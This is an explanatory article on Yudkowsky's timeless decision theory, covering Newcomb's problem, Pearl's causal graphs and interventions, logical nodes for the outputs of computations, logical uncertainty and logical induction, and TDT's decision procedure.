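# Timeless decision theory and its causal graphs with logical nodes

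## Newcomb's problem and causal graphs

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of how an agent should choose among possible acts, given its beliefs and wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher, sketched it in forum posts in 2009 and set it out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a paper from the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Competing decision theories agree in most everyday situations. They can recommend different acts when something already correlates with what the agent is about to do, for example because somebody has predicted it.

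Two older rules dominate decision theory. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent picks the act that would be the best news to hear of. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it picks the act that it expects to have the best effects. Yudkowsky rejected both but kept most of CDT's machinery, the causal graph. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that form no loops, in which each variable depends directly only on those with arrows into it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to reason with such diagrams. TDT adds nodes for the outputs of abstract computations, including the computation that is the agent's own decision.

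### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. A superintelligent being, the Predictor, sets two boxes in front of a player. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only box B or take both. Before making the offer, the Predictor predicted the player's choice. If it expected the player to take only box B, it put the million inside, and if it expected the player to take both, it left box B empty. The Predictor has since left, and nothing can now change what the box contains. In Yudkowsky's telling, the player has watched the Predictor get a thousand earlier games right, including some where people took one box and some where they took both.

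| | Box B holds $1,000,000 | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers point to past results, in which everyone who took only box B left with a million dollars and everyone who took both boxes left with a thousand. Two-boxers argue that taking both pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. They appeal to the dominance principle, which tells an agent to prefer one act to another when it does better in every possible state of the world, provided that the choice cannot causally affect which state is the actual one. To sharpen the intuition, Yudkowsky suggests imagining that box B has no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see what is inside but cannot signal. Whatever the friend sees, the player gets more by taking both.

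The obvious challenge to a two-boxer is to ask why she isn't rich if she is so rational. Yudkowsky's January 2008 post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* quotes the best-known answer, from the philosopher James Joyce's book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel, explains that she is the type who takes the money and that the psychologist who plays the Predictor's part knew it, so she took the $1,000, which was the most she was ever going to get. She may wish she were like Irene, the one-boxer, but that is a wish for the options Irene had, not a reason to endorse what Irene did with them. Yudkowsky disagrees. He argues that the Predictor rewards the choice regardless of the reasoning behind it, so Rachel envies only Irene's choice, which she could have made herself.

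Rachel imagines choosing differently while the contents of the box stay as they are, whereas Yudkowsky imagines her both choosing differently and having been the sort of person who would. They disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining an act that one may never perform, and causal graphs provide a way to specify this exactly.

### Seeing a wet sidewalk and wetting one

Yudkowsky borrows Pearl's example of a slippery sidewalk. The season affects how likely it is to rain and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and sprinkler both affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. The graph therefore has five nodes and five arrows: two out of the season, two into wetness, and one from wetness to slipperiness. Attach to each node a table of probabilities given its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), and the probability of any complete state of affairs follows:

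p(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = p(season) × p(rain | season) × p(sprinkler | season) × p(wet | rain, sprinkler) × p(slippery | wet)

Yudkowsky assigns a probability of 25% to it being summer, 80% to no rain given summer, 30% to the sprinkler being on given summer, 99% to the sidewalk being wet given that the sprinkler is on and it is not raining, and 80% to the sidewalk being slippery given that it is wet. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 4.8% that all five are true.

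Any joint probability can be written as a product in which each variable is conditional on all the earlier ones, so this factorization rules nothing out. The graph's formula leaves out some of those conditions, and each omission is a claim that observation could refute. For example, the graph implies that once we know about the rain and the sprinkler, the season doesn't help us predict whether the sidewalk is wet. The graph's formula also requires fewer numbers. If each of the five variables had two values, an unrestricted distribution would take 31 separate numbers, while the graph takes 11. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives the general form, in which the joint probability is the product of every variable's probability given its parents.

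The arrows in a causal graph carry information that correlation alone does not. If rain makes a wet sidewalk more probable, then seeing a wet sidewalk makes rain more probable. This correlation fits three explanations equally well: rain wets sidewalks, wet sidewalks cause rain, or something else causes both. Experiments can distinguish them. Pouring water on the sidewalk doesn't bring rain, which rules out the second explanation, and seeding the clouds makes the sidewalk wet, which rules out the third. Passive observation can sometimes reveal the direction too. Within a single season, if rain and a sprinkler are independent causes of wetness, they are uncorrelated until one looks at the sidewalk. Once the sidewalk is known to be wet, the absence of rain makes it likely that the sprinkler is on. If wetness caused both, they would be correlated before one looked at the sidewalk and uncorrelated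 afterward.

Pearl's notation for the experimental case is do(X = x), and Yudkowsky's paper writes the same thing with a hat over the x. An intervention sets a variable by hand. To compute its results, delete every arrow into that variable, fix its value, and leave the rest of the graph alone. For somebody who pours water on the sidewalk the formula becomes:

p(season, rain, sprinkler, slippery | do(wet)) = p(season) × p(rain | season) × p(sprinkler | season) × p(slippery | wet)

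The factor for wetness is gone because rain and the sprinkler no longer determine whether the sidewalk is wet. Suppose for simplicity that either one is certain to wet the sidewalk and that nothing else does. With the summer probabilities of 20% for rain and 30% for the sprinkler, the sidewalk is then wet 44% of the time. A person who sees it wet should raise the probability of rain from 20% to about 45%, but a person who has just emptied a bucket over it should leave the probability at 20%, though both expect the sidewalk to be slippery.

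Programmers may find it easier to treat the graph as a list of assignments, one per variable. Each sets its variable to a fixed function of its parents and a background term, usually written u, for everything the model leaves out. An intervention replaces one assignment with a constant. In a September 2009 forum post, *Decision theory*, Anna Salamon shows how interventions give meaning to sentences about what would have happened. To work out whether more people would have been on the beach last Wednesday if it had been sunny, we keep the day as Wednesday, set the weather to sunny, ignore the season's usual influence on the weather, and compute the crowd. A person deciding what to do needs such answers about each option, including those she will reject. Salamon admits that the user must still translate an English "if" into a list of nodes to set. The do-operator also requires a graph, because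 a table of probabilities alone does not determine the effects of an intervention, as the three stories about rain show.

### Two dice sums on distant planets

The formula for the sidewalk is valid only if the background terms are independent of one another. Pearl calls this requirement the Markov condition, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with a story about dice.

Someone rolls a six-sided die, writes the result on two slips of paper, seals each in its own envelope, and sends one to Outer Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place, a confederate rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. The two confederates time their rolls so that light could not travel from one roll to the other. An observer who has seen none of the numbers wants to draw a causal graph of the situation.

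A causal graph whose only nodes are the two dice and the two sums fails the Markov condition, because both envelopes hold the same unknown number. The graph has an arrow from the Mongolian die to the Mongolian sum and another from the Neptunian die to the Neptunian sum, with the envelope's number in the background term of each sum. Each half is correct on its own. For example, if the Mongolian die shows 5, the sums from 6 to 11 are equally likely. But nothing connects the halves, so the graph treats the two sums as independent. Suppose the Mongolian sum is 10. The envelope then holds at least a 4, so the Neptunian sum must be at least 5. The graph still gives a Neptunian sum of 4 its original probability of 1 in 12, although that sum is now impossible. It also leaves a Neptunian sum of 10 at 1 in 12, when the correct probability is now 1 in 6.

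One could draw a dashed line between the two sums to show that their background terms are correlated. Graphs with such lines are useful for some purposes, but the simple product formula no longer holds for them, and the observer can't compute the joint probabilities. It is better to give the envelope its own node, with arrows to both sums. Each confederate's die can then serve as the background term for the sum at that confederate's location, and the two dice are independent. The new graph has only three nodes and gives the right probabilities.

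Suppose the observer opens an envelope and finds a 4. If the observer then learns that the sum in Mongolia is 10, they can infer that the die there came up 6, but they learn nothing more about the sum on Neptune. The envelope's value screens off one sum from the other, meaning that the two correlated sums become independent once the value is known.

A person who knows that one sock of a pair is black can infer at once that its partner near Proxima Centauri is black too. The inference changes only the person's map of the universe, and no influence travels between the socks. Yudkowsky takes from Pearl the lesson that an unexplained correlation is a sign that the causal graph is incomplete. If two coins tossed far apart matched a thousand times in a row, a good explanation would have one thing affecting the other or a third thing affecting both. Yudkowsky later uses this lesson to argue that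 the output of a computation needs a node too.

### The two older rules, and the graph that leads to two-boxing

EDT and CDT both tell an agent to maximise expected utility, an average of how much the agent values each outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability. Yudkowsky's illustration is ice cream. Someone who values chocolate at 10, vanilla at 5 and nothing at 0 should give up a 10% chance of chocolate for a 30% chance of vanilla, since 1.5 is more than 1. The same person should give up a 90% chance of vanilla for a 50% chance of chocolate, since 5 is more than 4.5. The two theories disagree about which probabilities to use. With u(x) for the utility of outcome x, and a for the act, the expected utilities are:

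EDT: EU(a) = Σ u(x) p(x | a)

CDT: EU(a) = Σ u(x) p(x | do(a))

The expected utility of an act is a sum over all outcomes. The evidential agent treats its own act as evidence about what caused it, just as a wet sidewalk is evidence of rain. The causal agent treats its act as an intervention, like pouring a bucket of water on the sidewalk, which gives no information about whether it rained.

EDT needs no graph for Newcomb's problem. Suppose that half of the earlier players took one box, half took two, and the Predictor never erred. The probability that box B is full is then 1 given one-boxing and 0 given two-boxing, so the evidential agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes only box B. The agent still one-boxes if the Predictor is right 99% of the time, the case Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use in *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper that introduced TDT's successor. The expected value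 is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one-boxing and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for two-boxing. They add that an agent already certain which act it will perform cannot condition on the other, which has probability zero, and that with such extreme beliefs the formula can be made to support anything.

CDT requires a causal graph of the problem, and it is not obvious where the arrows go. The act correlates with the prediction but comes too late to cause it. The prediction doesn't cause the act either, since changing the prediction would not change the player's choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes this point and concludes that a graph in which every arrow is causal needs a common cause of the two. In Yudkowsky's graph, the common cause is the agent's state of mind at 7:00 a.m., which the Predictor examines. The Predictor fills box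 B or leaves it empty at 7:30, and the agent acts at 8:00. Arrows run from the agent's earlier state to both the act and the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of box B. The contents and the act together determine the payoff.

As a description of the record, the graph is fine. It has the same form as the graph with the envelope, and it accounts for the correlation between acts and contents without any influence running backwards in time. The causal agent now evaluates its options by intervening on the act, and therefore deletes the arrow into the act from the earlier state. That arrow was part of the only path that connected the act with the contents of box B. With the arrow gone, the probability that box B is full is the same whichever act the agent supposes. Call it p. Following the calculation of Yudkowsky and Soares, with dollars standing in for utility:

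Take only box B: p × $1,000,000

Take both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more for every value of p. This is the dominance argument again, with "cannot causally affect" represented by a deleted arrow.

The value of p doesn't affect the agent's choice, but it does affect how much the agent expects to win. An agent who used the historical frequency of one half would expect $501,000 from taking both boxes and would receive $1,000. In an August 2009 post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky objects that the surgery gives poor predictions in this sort of case. The objection is fair against that agent, but not necessarily against a careful one. A causal agent that understands its own reasoning can work out that the Predictor foresaw its two-boxing, set p close to zero, and correctly expect about $1,000,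 but it still takes both boxes. Yudkowsky's paper describes this reasoning, as an evidential theorist would see it, as "the cleverest argument ever devised for predictably losing $999,000."

A defender of CDT can reply that the method is supposed to delete the arrow. Someone who wets a sidewalk with a bucket has no reason to conclude that it rained, and the contents of box B are as settled as the weather, so the graph represents them correctly. But the person with the bucket is outside the system of season, rain and sprinkler, while the player's act comes from the same state that the Predictor examined. Cutting the arrow therefore means supposing that an unchanged agent acts differently. In the August post, Yudkowsky objects that Pearl's surgery requires agents to pretend that their actions are divorced from the rest of the universe, and he takes this as a reason to look for a better place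 to cut. TDT keeps the graph and the surgery but intervenes on a node for the decision computation instead of the act, and a TDT agent takes only box B.

### From forum posts to a paper

Parts of the idea were circulating before Yudkowsky wrote down his version. Wei Dai, a regular participant in these discussions, later said that a July 2002 mailing-list message by Hal Finney had come close to some of the ideas behind TDT, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology that Issa Rice began. The chronology also lists Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* as a forerunner.

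By January 2008 Yudkowsky had his own theory but had given up on writing it up. In his post about Rachel and Irene, he explained that the draft had started to turn into a small book and that he had more important books to write. He also explained that the problem mattered to his work because a machine that can rewrite its own code and expects to meet a Predictor will stop being a two-boxer if it can, and he wanted to know what kind of agent it would turn itself into.

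The name appeared in July 2009 in a LessWrong post, *Timeless Decision Theory*, subtitled "Problems I Can't Solve". Yudkowsky called the theory "tentatively labeled", said that a proper account would take a long series of posts, and asked for help with the cases it didn't cover. Some readers were displeased, and one compared him to an Einstein asking for help with black holes before publishing general relativity. On 13 August Dai posted a rival proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which grew into updateless decision theory. He also asked why Yudkowsky had not mentioned earlier that his theory was mainly about uncertainty over logical facts. Yudkowsky replied on 19 August with the list of ingredients, which includes a one-sentence version of TDT that begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement".

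The long version came out the next year. In September 2010, a reader of the first circulated copy, a 111-page manuscript, complained in a forum comment about its expository writing. The reader had skipped ahead to the section on the decision procedure, hoping for an equation, but found that Yudkowsky had put off the formal statement. The copy ended with a note that the text broke off there. A tidier copy with a fuller bibliography followed.

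Yudkowsky describes the paper's aim as "a novel formal foundational treatment of Newcomblike problems", meaning Newcomb's problem and the many problems related to it. He promises a theory that takes one box, cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma under certain conditions, and agrees with CDT in medical cases where a gene causes both a habit and a disease. He also sets out to show that evidential and causal agents able to alter themselves would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. Yudkowsky notes that a reader can use the new diagrams to analyse these problems without adopting the new decision rule.

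## The output of a computation as a node

In the example of the two dice sums, both places shared a number that the graph left out, and adding a node for that number fixed the graph. Yudkowsky's first addition to causal graphs is a node for the output of a computation, which fixes the graph in the same way when the two places share only a piece of arithmetic.

### Two calculators

One calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune. At 5 p.m. on Tuesday, Earth time, each will compute 678 × 987 and display the result. They are too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. Beforehand, an observer inspects both machines transistor by transistor and is satisfied that each will multiply correctly. She doesn't do the multiplication herself, but a trustworthy source tells her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. She has no reason to favour one over the other, so she gives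 each a probability of 50%.

An ordinary causal graph of this has five nodes. The factory that made the calculators has an arrow to the state of each machine, and each machine's state has an arrow to its display. The factory explains why the machines are alike, but it can't explain any correlation that remains after the inspection, because the observer now knows everything about the machines that the factory could have told her. In this graph, knowing the state of both machines screens off one display from the other:

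p(both show 669186 | machines) = p(Mongolia shows 669186 | machines) × p(Neptune shows 669186 | machines) = 50% × 50% = 25%

The other three combinations also get 25% each, including the two in which the screens disagree. But the observer is sure that the screens will agree, so the probability should be 50% that both show 669186 and zero that they disagree.

Yudkowsky turns the mistake into money with four bets:

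| The bet wins if | Price | Payout | Chance of winning, five-node graph | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia shows 669186 | $1 | $10 | 50% | 50% |
| Neptune shows 669168 | $1 | $10 | 50% | 50% |
| Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168 | $0.10 | $100 | 25% | 0% |
| Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168 | $2 | $2.10 | 75% | 100% |

The first two tickets are good bets on either set of figures. The third ticket can never win, yet an agent who trusted the five-node graph would value it at $25 and pay ten cents for it. The fourth ticket always wins, since one of its two conditions holds whichever answer is right, but the same agent would value it at about $1.58 and so turn down a certain profit of ten cents.

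Adding a sixth node for the product of 678 and 987, with an arrow to each display, fixes the graph. Each display then depends on the state of its machine and on the product. The observer's 50% probability applies once, to the product, instead of separately to each screen. If the product is 669186, both screens show it, so the probability that both show 669186 equals the probability that the product is 669186.

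The same graph also works for unreliable calculators. Suppose each calculator has an independent 1% chance of a radiation strike that makes it show the wrong number of the two. If the Mongolian screen shows 669186, the probability that this is the product rises from 50% to 99%, and the probability that Neptune shows it too becomes 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 98%. An observer who already knew from another source that the product is 669186 would assign a 99% probability to Neptune showing it, whatever the Mongolian screen showed. Knowing the product screens off the two displays from each other, just as knowing the number in the envelope screened off the dice sums.

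An ordinary die doesn't need such a node. Once someone has examined the die and its surroundings as completely as physics allows, no event elsewhere can tell them more about how it will land, even if they can't work out the result. But someone who has inspected one of the calculators just as completely can still learn what it will show by looking at the other's distant screen. A logically omniscient observer, who knew every consequence of her own beliefs, would already know this from inspecting either machine. Other observers need the node because, as Yudkowsky puts it, "we do not always have enough computing power to know what we believe."

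The contrast with dice is not entirely sharp. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) points out that if the universe is deterministic, all probabilities could count as uncertainty about what the laws of physics imply, and it raises the question of where physical uncertainty should end and logical uncertainty begin. The answer makes little difference to how the graph is drawn. Yudkowsky asks for a separate node when more than one physical process carries out the same computation. A fully examined die in a deterministic world may also amount to a computation with an unknown output. But if nothing else runs that computation, its node would have only one arrow leading out, and the die's own background term can represent the uncertainty instead.

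### What the node stands for

The new node stands for the output of a computation, not an algorithm. "Multiply by X" is an algorithm, a template whose output varies with its input. Setting X to 987 and the input to 678 gives a computation, which has every input fixed and exactly one output. If the node stood for multiplication in general, a calculator working out 2 × 3 would depend on the same node as one working out 678 × 987, and the graph would require both to show the same number. Yudkowsky assumes that the same computation has the same output everywhere, and remarks that nobody has yet found a place where 2 + 2 = 5.

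Nobody can observe a logical node directly. To find out what 678 × 987 is, a person has to observe a physical process that they believe tracks the product, such as a calculator, pencil marks on paper, or their own neurons as they multiply. In the graph, an arrow runs from the product to each of these processes. The node is a latent variable in the statistical sense, meaning that its value is inferred from its observed effects.

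The arrows run only from the product to the physical events. Observing an event can still provide evidence about the product, just as a wet sidewalk makes rain more probable, but intervening on the event doesn't change the product. If a vandal paints 669168 over the Mongolian screen, neither the product nor the display on Neptune changes. An arrow from the screen to the product would imply that both do.

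Yudkowsky claims only that *uncertainty* about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a common cause. It supports the same inferences, and learning the output makes the physical results independent in the same way. His label for the node, the "Platonic output", invites the objection that he treats numbers as causing what appears on screens, but he denies claiming that computations exist as Platonic objects. "If you want objective reality, look at Feynman diagrams, not decision diagrams," he writes. He notes that fundamental physics contains no calculators either, yet a graph with a node labelled "calculator" can predict well.

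On this reading, the graph combines two kinds of ignorance. The observer may not know which possible world she is in, for instance whether radiation has struck a circuit. She may also not know what her beliefs imply, so she has to consider worlds that are in fact contradictory, which Yudkowsky, following the philosopher Max Cresswell, calls "impossible possible worlds". A world where both screens correctly show 669168 is one of these, and the observer gives it 50% because she can't yet see the contradiction. The logical node excludes worlds where the same computation gives different results on two working machines, because she can already see that those are contradictory.

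The denial of Platonism seems fair as long as we use the graph only for prediction, because the four bets are right whatever kind of thing numbers are. But TDT also intervenes on nodes of this kind, and it's harder to say what we are supposing when we intervene.

### Can a fixed product have a probability?

A frequentist, for whom probabilities are long-run frequencies, will object to assigning a probability to the output of a computation. The product of 678 and 987 is always the same number, so it can't be 669186 half the time, and giving that answer a probability of 50% is nonsense to a frequentist.

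Yudkowsky replies that this would rule out too much. A die roll that somebody has already written down and sealed in an envelope is fixed too, yet few people would refuse to bet on it at a probability of one in six. He also borrows an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, a barrel with 30 red and 10 white balls. Even if the churning of the barrel is entirely deterministic, the probability of drawing red is 75%, because it measures the ignorance of the person drawing, and people can be ignorant of arithmetic too. Finally, he says that he flipped a coin to decide which of the two candidate answers to list first, and asks whether we may at least say that the first one has a 50% chance of being right. This argument is less persuasive, because a frequentist can grant that the coin puts the right answer first half the time and still decline, once it has landed, to assign a probability to 669186.

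In his main reply, Yudkowsky imagines that the frequentist must pick one of two gambles. In the first, she is shot if the product is 669186. In the second, she is shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, so she has a 15 in 16 chance of dying. A sensible person who hasn't worked out the product takes the first gamble. The product is in fact 669186, so she would be shot, but she chose well given what she knew. By varying the second gamble, we could show that she acts as though the probability were very close to 50%. Calculating expected utility requires such a number, whatever she prefers to call it. Yudkowsky allows that a better decision rule might one day work without probabilities, but he knows of none.

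That answer seems good enough for someone who has to act, and recent work often takes such probabilities for granted. For example, the AI system proposed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) assigns probabilities other than 0 and 1 to statements whose truth is already determined, which the paper attributes to limited computing resources.

Probability theory raises a worse difficulty. Yudkowsky supports the betting reply with the Dutch book argument, on which anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept some set of bets that is certain to lose. But under those laws every logical truth has a probability of 1, so the observer's 50% already breaks them. Anyone who has done the multiplication can take her money by selling her tickets on 669168. The last digits alone settle the answer, since 8 × 7 = 56 means the product must end in 6, and only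 one of the candidates does.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues make the same point with the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because any statement implies a logical truth. A statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. They trace recognition of the problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

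The betting argument shows that people need to assign probabilities to the possible values of unknown products, but not which probabilities to assign. Yudkowsky gives no method for choosing them. He regards this as separate from the decision procedure and thinks "ask a human mathematician" will do for now. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* still lists it among TDT's open problems.

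### Logical induction, and whether it supplies a graph

The 2016 paper offers a partial solution by weakening the Dutch book test. The new test uses a market in which every sentence of a formal language has a share, worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every share, which is its probability for the sentence, while a slow theorem-prover releases proved statements. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited sum. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed. The reasoner therefore has to be safe, in the long run, only from bookmakers with this limited computing power, rather than from one who knows all of mathematics.

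This criterion is still demanding. If the market kept offering even odds on products with impossible last digits, a trader who multiplied last digits could profit forever, so the prices have to reflect the rule. Where no easily computed rule exists, they have to settle on the right frequencies. Suppose, for example, that late digits of π are hard to predict. If prices for the sentences "the nth digit of π is a 7" kept falling below, say, 9 cents, a trader could buy each time. About a tenth of the shares would pay out a dollar, so the trader would gain more than a cent per share on average. A logical inductor's prices for these sentences therefore approach 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet the criterion, and that its probabilities are logically consistent in the limit.

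Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is a disappointing source of numbers for a causal graph, and they call it impractical themselves. It is extremely slow, nobody can compute how long its prices take to become good, and there is no obvious way to direct its computation to a chosen question. Its guarantees concern the long run, so they don't determine what anyone should pay for a ticket on 678 × 987 on a particular day. It is still a standard reference, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to logical uncertainty.

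*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, June 2026) proves that no computable function can give every theorem of ordinary arithmetic a probability of 1 and also assign probabilities that add up correctly over sentences that provably exclude each other. This is why one shouldn't hope for full consistency at any finite stage. If such a function existed, a program could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, each time adding either the sentence or its negation, whichever kept the probability of the whole collection above zero. The program would produce a computable, consistent set of sentences that settles every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

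The best one can get is a function that a computer approaches through successive guesses, with no way to tell how close the current guess is. Logical induction fits this pattern, since its daily prices are computable but become consistent only in the limit. Mercier and colleagues say they still don't know how to define a computable probability function that learns logically. They suggest trying impossible worlds and requiring only that a reasoner who has learned both A and that A implies B be certain of B.

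None of this work yields a graph. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences, and probabilities alone don't determine the direction of any arrows, as the example of the rain and the sidewalk showed. Garrabrant and colleagues also explain why Markov logic networks, which are built from logical formulas, are poorly suited to representing computations. Such a network would need a node for every intermediate state of the program on every input, so reasoning with it would be hardly easier than running the program. Yudkowsky can use one node for the whole multiplication because somebody has already inspected the machines and recognised that both are doing the same calculation. Five years after his paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) still said it was unclear how to encode logical relations in a graph.

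Scott Garrabrant, lead author on *Logical Induction*, has since said that Pearl's framework copes poorly with variables that are copies of one another or otherwise determine one another (AXRP podcast, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, 2021). He observed that two calculators aren't strictly bound to agree, but in a high-level model they more or less are. If two variables carry the same information, he sees no sense in asking which of them a third one depends on. He instead chooses to "throw all the graphs away" and describe a situation by a set of independent factors, from which he then recovers an order in time.

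## The agent's own decision as a logical node

When two calculators are about to compute the product of 678 and 987, a causal graph needs a separate node for that product. Yudkowsky's second addition to causal graphs is a similar node for the agent's own decision. The agent represents its decision as the output of a computation, which may have more than one instantiation (a physical process that carries it out). A causal graph with such a node is a timeless decision diagram.

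### Why a decision belongs in the graph

The graph used to compute the effects of do(X = x) usually omits the decision to set X, but Pearl also has a version that includes it. In that version, each variable that an experimenter can manipulate gets an extra parent representing her act, with the value "idle" when she leaves the variable alone. This extra node has no parents, but the act can still have causes. The season has no parents in the sidewalk graph either, although it depends on the Earth's tilt and orbit. The missing arrows just mean that the season's causes affect the other variables only through the season.

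Human decisions often fail this condition. Someone testing whether wetting a sidewalk causes rain may wait for a shower to end before pouring the water, so her pouring will be correlated with dry weather. Clinical researchers face the same problem, which is why they flip coins to decide which patients get a drug. On Yudkowsky's account, the coin helps only if it is independent of the other causes in the graph, and even a fair coin may not be. If researchers reuse the flips that divided the same patients in a trial of another drug, they won't be able to distinguish the effects of the two drugs.

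Yudkowsky concludes that a causal graph should allow decisions to have parents, including the decision of the agent using the graph. He proposes a computation as the parent.

### Andy and his simulation

Andy's mind runs on hardware that can be copied, either because he was uploaded from a human brain to a computer or because his species has always run on such hardware. If he starts in the same state and receives the same inputs, he does the same thing. At 7 a.m. he turns up to play Newcomb's game. The experimenters copy him and his surroundings, run the copy through the game, and put the million in box B only if the simulated Andy takes just that box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy chooses. Both Andys hear the same recording, which says that the experimenters have already filled box B or left it empty, and this is true when the original hears it.

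Nothing Andy does at 8 a.m. can change the contents of the box, so the timing is what causal decision theorists have always required. But unless the hardware fails, this Predictor cannot be wrong, just as two working calculators cannot give different answers to the same multiplication. Yudkowsky offers the example partly as a reply to philosophers who think Newcomb's problem is logically impossible.

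Suppose an observer has examined Andy's state at 7 a.m. completely but can't work out what he will do. If that state were the only common cause in her graph, it would screen off the simulated choice from the real one, and she would have to treat them as independent. This is the mistake that the five-node graph made with the calculators, and a logical node corrects it. Call the node D, for the output of Andy's decision computation. The diagram then has these arrows:

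- from Andy's state at 7 a.m. to the simulated choice and to the real one
- from D to the same two choices
- from the simulated choice to the contents of box B

The contents of box B and Andy's real choice together determine the payoff. If the observer thinks it 60% likely that Andy's computation will output "one box", she must also think it 60% likely that box B is full.

Andy can use the same diagram for his own decision. Yudkowsky contrasts him with Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games. When Bob sees another player take only box B, he confidently predicts that it holds a million dollars. On his own turn, he evaluates his options with a different graph, in which his choice is not evidence of what the box contains. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case.

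In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), a post that began as an answer to Gary Drescher, Yudkowsky responds to the objection that drawing both arrows out of D simply builds one-boxing into the premises. He considers an agent that has read its own source code and enough of the Predictor's to know that the Predictor contains a copy of that code and will run it. The agent doesn't yet know what it will do, but it expects its act to match the Predictor's. Neither act causes the other, and the agent has already inspected the physical causes they share. The Markov condition therefore requires a common ancestor that the agent hasn't observed, and the output of the decision computation is the natural candidate. Yudkowsky invites readers to find another causal graph that fits the same facts.

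I find no gap in this for programs with readable code, but people are harder.

A human player has never inspected her own brain in this way, so the correlation might come from some ordinary trait that the Predictor has noticed and she has not.

### The procedure

Yudkowsky's paper puts the decision rule into one sentence. The agent works out expected utility conditional on each possible output of the very computation that is doing the working out, and returns the output that scores highest. His posts from 2009 supply more of the steps:

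1. Draw the causal graph, with logical nodes for the unknown outputs of computations. One of these, D, stands for the output of the decision computation now running.
2. Condition on what the agent knows about the initial state of that computation, such as its code and its preferences.
3. Take one possible output, d. Delete any arrows into D and set D = d.
4. Recompute everything downstream of D, including events that lie in the past, such as the Predictor's simulation. Calculate the expected utility.
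5. Repeat for every other possible output, and return the best one.

With s for the known initial state, the formula is:

TDT: EU(d) = Σ u(x) p(x | do(D = d), s)

CDT has do(a) in the same place, where a is the physical act.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* has a version closer to program code:

argmax over A of Σ Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

"Argmax" picks out the action A with the highest total, the sum runs over outcomes O, and the boxed arrow means "if it were the case that ..., then ...". "This computation" refers to the formula itself, a self-reference that Yudkowsky would write with a "Gödelian diagonal", the technique Kurt Gödel used to construct a statement of arithmetic about its own provability. On each pass, the surgery assumes an output and works out what follows, so the formula doesn't have to run itself to find its own output,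 which would lead to an endless series of runs within runs.

The paper speaks of expected utility "conditional upon" an output, which sounds like EDT, while the posts speak of surgery. In the simplest graphs the two amount to the same thing. If D has no parents, the joint probability of D and all the other variables is:

p(d, x₁, ..., xₙ) = p(d) × p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × ... × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

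Conditioning on D = d divides the joint probability by p(d), which cancels the first factor. Setting D = d deletes that factor. Both leave the product of the other factors with d filled in. As with EDT, conditioning works only if p(d) is above zero, whereas an agent can set D to an output it is certain not to give.

Conditioning on the output and setting it give different results if D has an unobserved parent. The first factor is then p(d | parent), which dividing by p(d) doesn't cancel, so conditioning changes the probability of the parent, while setting doesn't. The two operations also differ if the agent has already observed something downstream of D, such as the contents of box B. Conditioning holds that observation fixed, while TDT recomputes what the agent would have seen. Neither complication affects Andy.

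An example from Drescher shows why an agent might need the surgery anyway. An agent can choose among several actions, where action Ai is worth i. It works out that A7 is worth 7, then considers A6. It knows that it always picks an action of the highest value, so it infers that if it picks A6, A6 must be worth at least 7. The inference is sound even though A6 is actually worth 6. In his reply, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky blocks the inference by cutting the supposed output off from everything that would have produced it. The agent can then infer what an output leads to, but not why it would have given that output.

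### What TDT does in Newcomb's problem

If D is set to "one box", both Andys take one box, so box B is full and the payoff is $1,000,000. If D is set to "both boxes", both Andys take both, so box B is empty and the payoff is $1,000. The computation therefore returns "one box", and because the simulated Andy runs it too, box B contains the million when the original Andy opens it.

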